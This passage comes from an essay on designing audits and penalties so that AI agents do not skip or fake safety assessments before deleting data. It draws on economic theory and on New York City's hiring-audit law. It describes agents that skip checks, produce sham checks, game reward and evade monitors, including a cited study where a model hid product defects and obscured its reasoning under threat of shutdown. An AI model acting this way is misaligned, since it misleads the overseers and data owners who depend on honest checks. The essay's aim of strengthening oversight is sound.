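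| Audit rate | To deter skipping | To deter shams, if auditors test the method | To deter shams, if auditors only compare results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 95 | 950 |
| 5% | 40 | 38 | 380 |
| 20% | 10 | 9.5 | 95 |

Heavy penalties can lead agents to run pointless checks when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly penalize one in ten of the justified skips they audit. With a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 380, the expected penalty for a justified skip is 1.9, so the agent will run a pointless check that costs 1. With a penalty of 40, the expected penalty is only 0.2, so the agent will skip the check.

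Better auditing is therefore often worth more than a heavier penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends improving the detection rate or choosing more carefully which controls to inspect, rather than hiring more auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in them, so the chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one year and 69% over three.

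### Habits and single skips

If the operator audits a random 2% of skips, the chance of catching at least one of n unjustified skips is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 87% for 100 skips, about 10% for five and 2% for one. Random audits are therefore good at exposing habitual unjustified skipping. They work particularly well for AI because thousands of copies of a model, all with the same habits, may be running at once. A hundred unjustified skips could accumulate within an hour, and an operator that catches one can then review all the others.

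An agent that skips a single high-stakes assessment will almost certainly escape an audit. In theory a large enough penalty would still deter it, but if skipping gained the agent 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 50,000. The audit would also come after the damage.

The operator should therefore audit a larger share of the skipped assessments where the stakes are higher. Suppose its agents skip 1,000 assessments a week, 990 for scratch files and ten for storage volumes, and it can audit 20 of them. A simple random sample would include a storage volume only about once every five weeks. The operator could instead audit all ten storage volume cases and ten of the scratch file cases.

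The audit rate needed to deter a skip also depends on how much the agent gains from it. If the largest penalty available is 100, a rate of just over 2% will deter a skip that gains the agent 2, but a gain of 20 requires a rate above 20%. If the agent gains 100 or more, even auditing every skip won't deter it, and the operator has to use a gate that requires the assessment before the action.

Sampling by stakes shouldn't have a sharp cut-off, because agents may learn to stay just below it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested for this by auditing a model in training whenever two measures of its output disagreed by more than a set amount. About 3.7% of the outputs bunched just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The first figure is barely distinguishable from zero, and the model didn't evade the audits on a large scale. Still, it seems sensible to raise the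 audit rate gradually with the stakes and never let it fall to zero.

Random selection improved the outputs about as much per audit as targeting did. Targeting focused on suspicious outputs rather than potentially damaging ones, so this result isn't an argument against sampling by stakes.

### Random audits in economic theory

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that knows its earnings and an investor who can learn them only through a costly audit. If the rules for when to audit are fixed, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm makes a fixed payment, and the investor audits it only if it says it can't pay.

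The audits target claims that would benefit whoever makes them. For an AI agent, these include "this needed no assessment", which saves it a check, and "I checked and found nothing". A report of serious danger needs less auditing because it usually stops the agent from going ahead with a deletion.

Townsend then shows that auditing at random can be better for both sides than always auditing a given claim. In later theory on income tax, a government should, in very general circumstances, audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers who are found to have told the truth. Rewards could help an operator that can't impose large penalties. If an audited agent earns a bonus B for a genuine check and faces a penalty F for a skipped one, and auditors sample both at the same rate a, checking is worth 8 + aB and skipping is worth 10 − aF. The agent checks if a(F + B) exceeds 2. With a 5% audit rate,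 a penalty of 20 is enough if the bonus is above 20.

An operator with too few auditors can also limit what its agents may do. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how someone should divide a good among people who all want as much as possible, when they can audit only some of those people. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people get. An operator might similarly cap how much data an agent can delete without an assessment.

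These results assume that the auditor commits to a plan in advance. An operator that decides each time whether to audit faces the paradox of penalties, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies to AI. Suppose an audit costs the operator 1 and catching an unjustified skip is worth 20 to it. Auditing is worthwhile only if the agent skips more than 5% of the time. If the agent skips less often, the operator stops auditing, and the agent starts skipping again. The skip rate therefore settles at about 5% whatever the penalty, and doubling the penalty only lets the operator audit half as often.

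Economists have debated how well this result holds when the game is repeated. But an operator can avoid the problem by having software draw the sample at a fixed rate and giving the auditors a budget that doesn't shrink when they find nothing.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is a real-world test of what happens when no one records skipped assessments. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law forbids employers to use automated tools in hiring or promotion unless they ensure that a bias audit has been done and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

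For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices. Some of the others surely didn't use such tools, and the sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates. But the main difficulty is that employers have great freedom to decide whether the law applies to them.

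A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that an employer can properly consider itself exempt if human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

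The law created no central register of audits and no formal way to challenge an employer that considers itself exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

Employers also have good reason to skip the audit. The maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to $547,500 a year, so an employer with a 2% chance of being fined expects to lose less than $11,000. A published audit that showed bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. A duty to publish bad results discourages testing, as it does with the product risks that Polinsky and Shavell studied.

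By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Some employers apparently withheld their results, since several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits compare the rates at which a tool selects members of different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail that test.

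The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff's review served as a back-check of the regulator, like the back-checks of auditors in Gujarat.

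Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. Even a flawless review of them couldn't have found an employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to find such evidence by relying on complaints.

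Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more staff, more money and a data analysis team, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city could go further and require every employer that uses screening software to file a short statement explaining why it considers itself exempt. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of them.

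Government bodies have the same weakness. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that a state audit found New York's motor vehicles department had exempted its own facial recognition system from AI review. New York City still relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

### What a penalty means for an AI agent

Most AI agents have no money, so they can't be fined as an employer can. Instead, the developer can lower the agent's reward during training when an audit finds an unjustified skip, which weakens whatever behaviour led to it. Some evidence suggests that this works for other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers deducted reward whenever they detected a model cheating on its training tasks. Increasing the deduction also reduced cheating on two other programming tests, from 38% to 15%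 on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

The deduction has to be large enough, since *HACKTRACE* found that weak penalties did not suppress cheating. The frequency of audits seems to matter too. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* kept the audit rate multiplied by the penalty constant, so a purely calculating agent would have treated every version alike. When 2% of outputs were audited with a penalty of 50, judges preferred the resulting model's answers 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% without audits. More frequent audits with milder penalties did better. The rare audits did, however, halve another measure, which the paper calls the capture index.

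A likely reason is that a model learns from the penalties it receives in training, not from the average penalty. Suppose training compares eight attempts at each task. With a 2% audit rate, there is an 85% chance that none is audited, in which case training favours the attempts that skipped the check. A developer should probably audit 20% of skips with a penalty a little above 10 before trying 2% with a penalty above 100.

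An agent usually doesn't learn from a single penalty after training, but the operator can revoke its permission to delete anything without approval. This protects the data even if it deters nothing, and it can also deter an agent that gives weight to future tasks. A deletion is worth 8 to a storage agent that checks, so being barred from the next six would lose it 48, enough to deter skipping the check at a 5% audit rate. The product team loses those deletions too, which gives it a reason to fix the agent but also to press the auditors to be lenient.

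The operator can also switch to another company's model. The developer then loses a customer, which gives it a reason to train its models to check.

Threatening the model itself looks riskier. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained a model to hide product defects from customers. They then trained it on documents describing a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat of shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. The model kept denying the defects, its reasoning became harder to interpret, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of its deceptive answers. Further training reversed both problems. An agent that faces replacement for skipping assessments without justification might similarly learn to hide the skips.

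### When training produces better shams

Training on audit results rewards an agent for passing audits, whether it checks properly or makes a more convincing sham. Suppose the operator audits 20% of recorded checks and deducts 20 from the agent's reward for each sham it detects. Shams then bring less reward on average than real checks, as long as auditors recognise more than about 48% of the shams they audit. But shams that get through bring more reward than real checks, so training reinforces them. If the share recognised falls below about 48%, shams become the agent's best option.

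Automated detectors can become worse at flagging cheating when a model is trained against their scores. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) built detectors' scores directly into the objective that training minimised. By the end of training, all of these detectors failed to flag examples of cheating at their original thresholds, even in runs where the model rarely cheated. When the paper instead used the scores to adjust the model's reward, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs. How a developer uses an audit result in training may matter as much as the result.

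Updating the audits can help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looked for new forms of cheating throughout training and added penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this produced better responses than training with a fixed reward model alone. But the method can detect only what a model openly writes. An agent may skip a check without writing anything about it, and an operator would still need the storage system's log to find those cases.

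The operator should also keep the results of some audits out of training, preferably audits that use different auditors and methods. If the audits used in training find that sham checks have fallen from 20% of recorded checks to 2%, but the separate audits still find 15%, then training has mostly taught the agent to avoid detection by the auditors used in training.

More penalties of the same kind would probably make that worse. The developer can instead restore the reward an agent loses by checking, which removes most of its reason to fake or skip an assessment.
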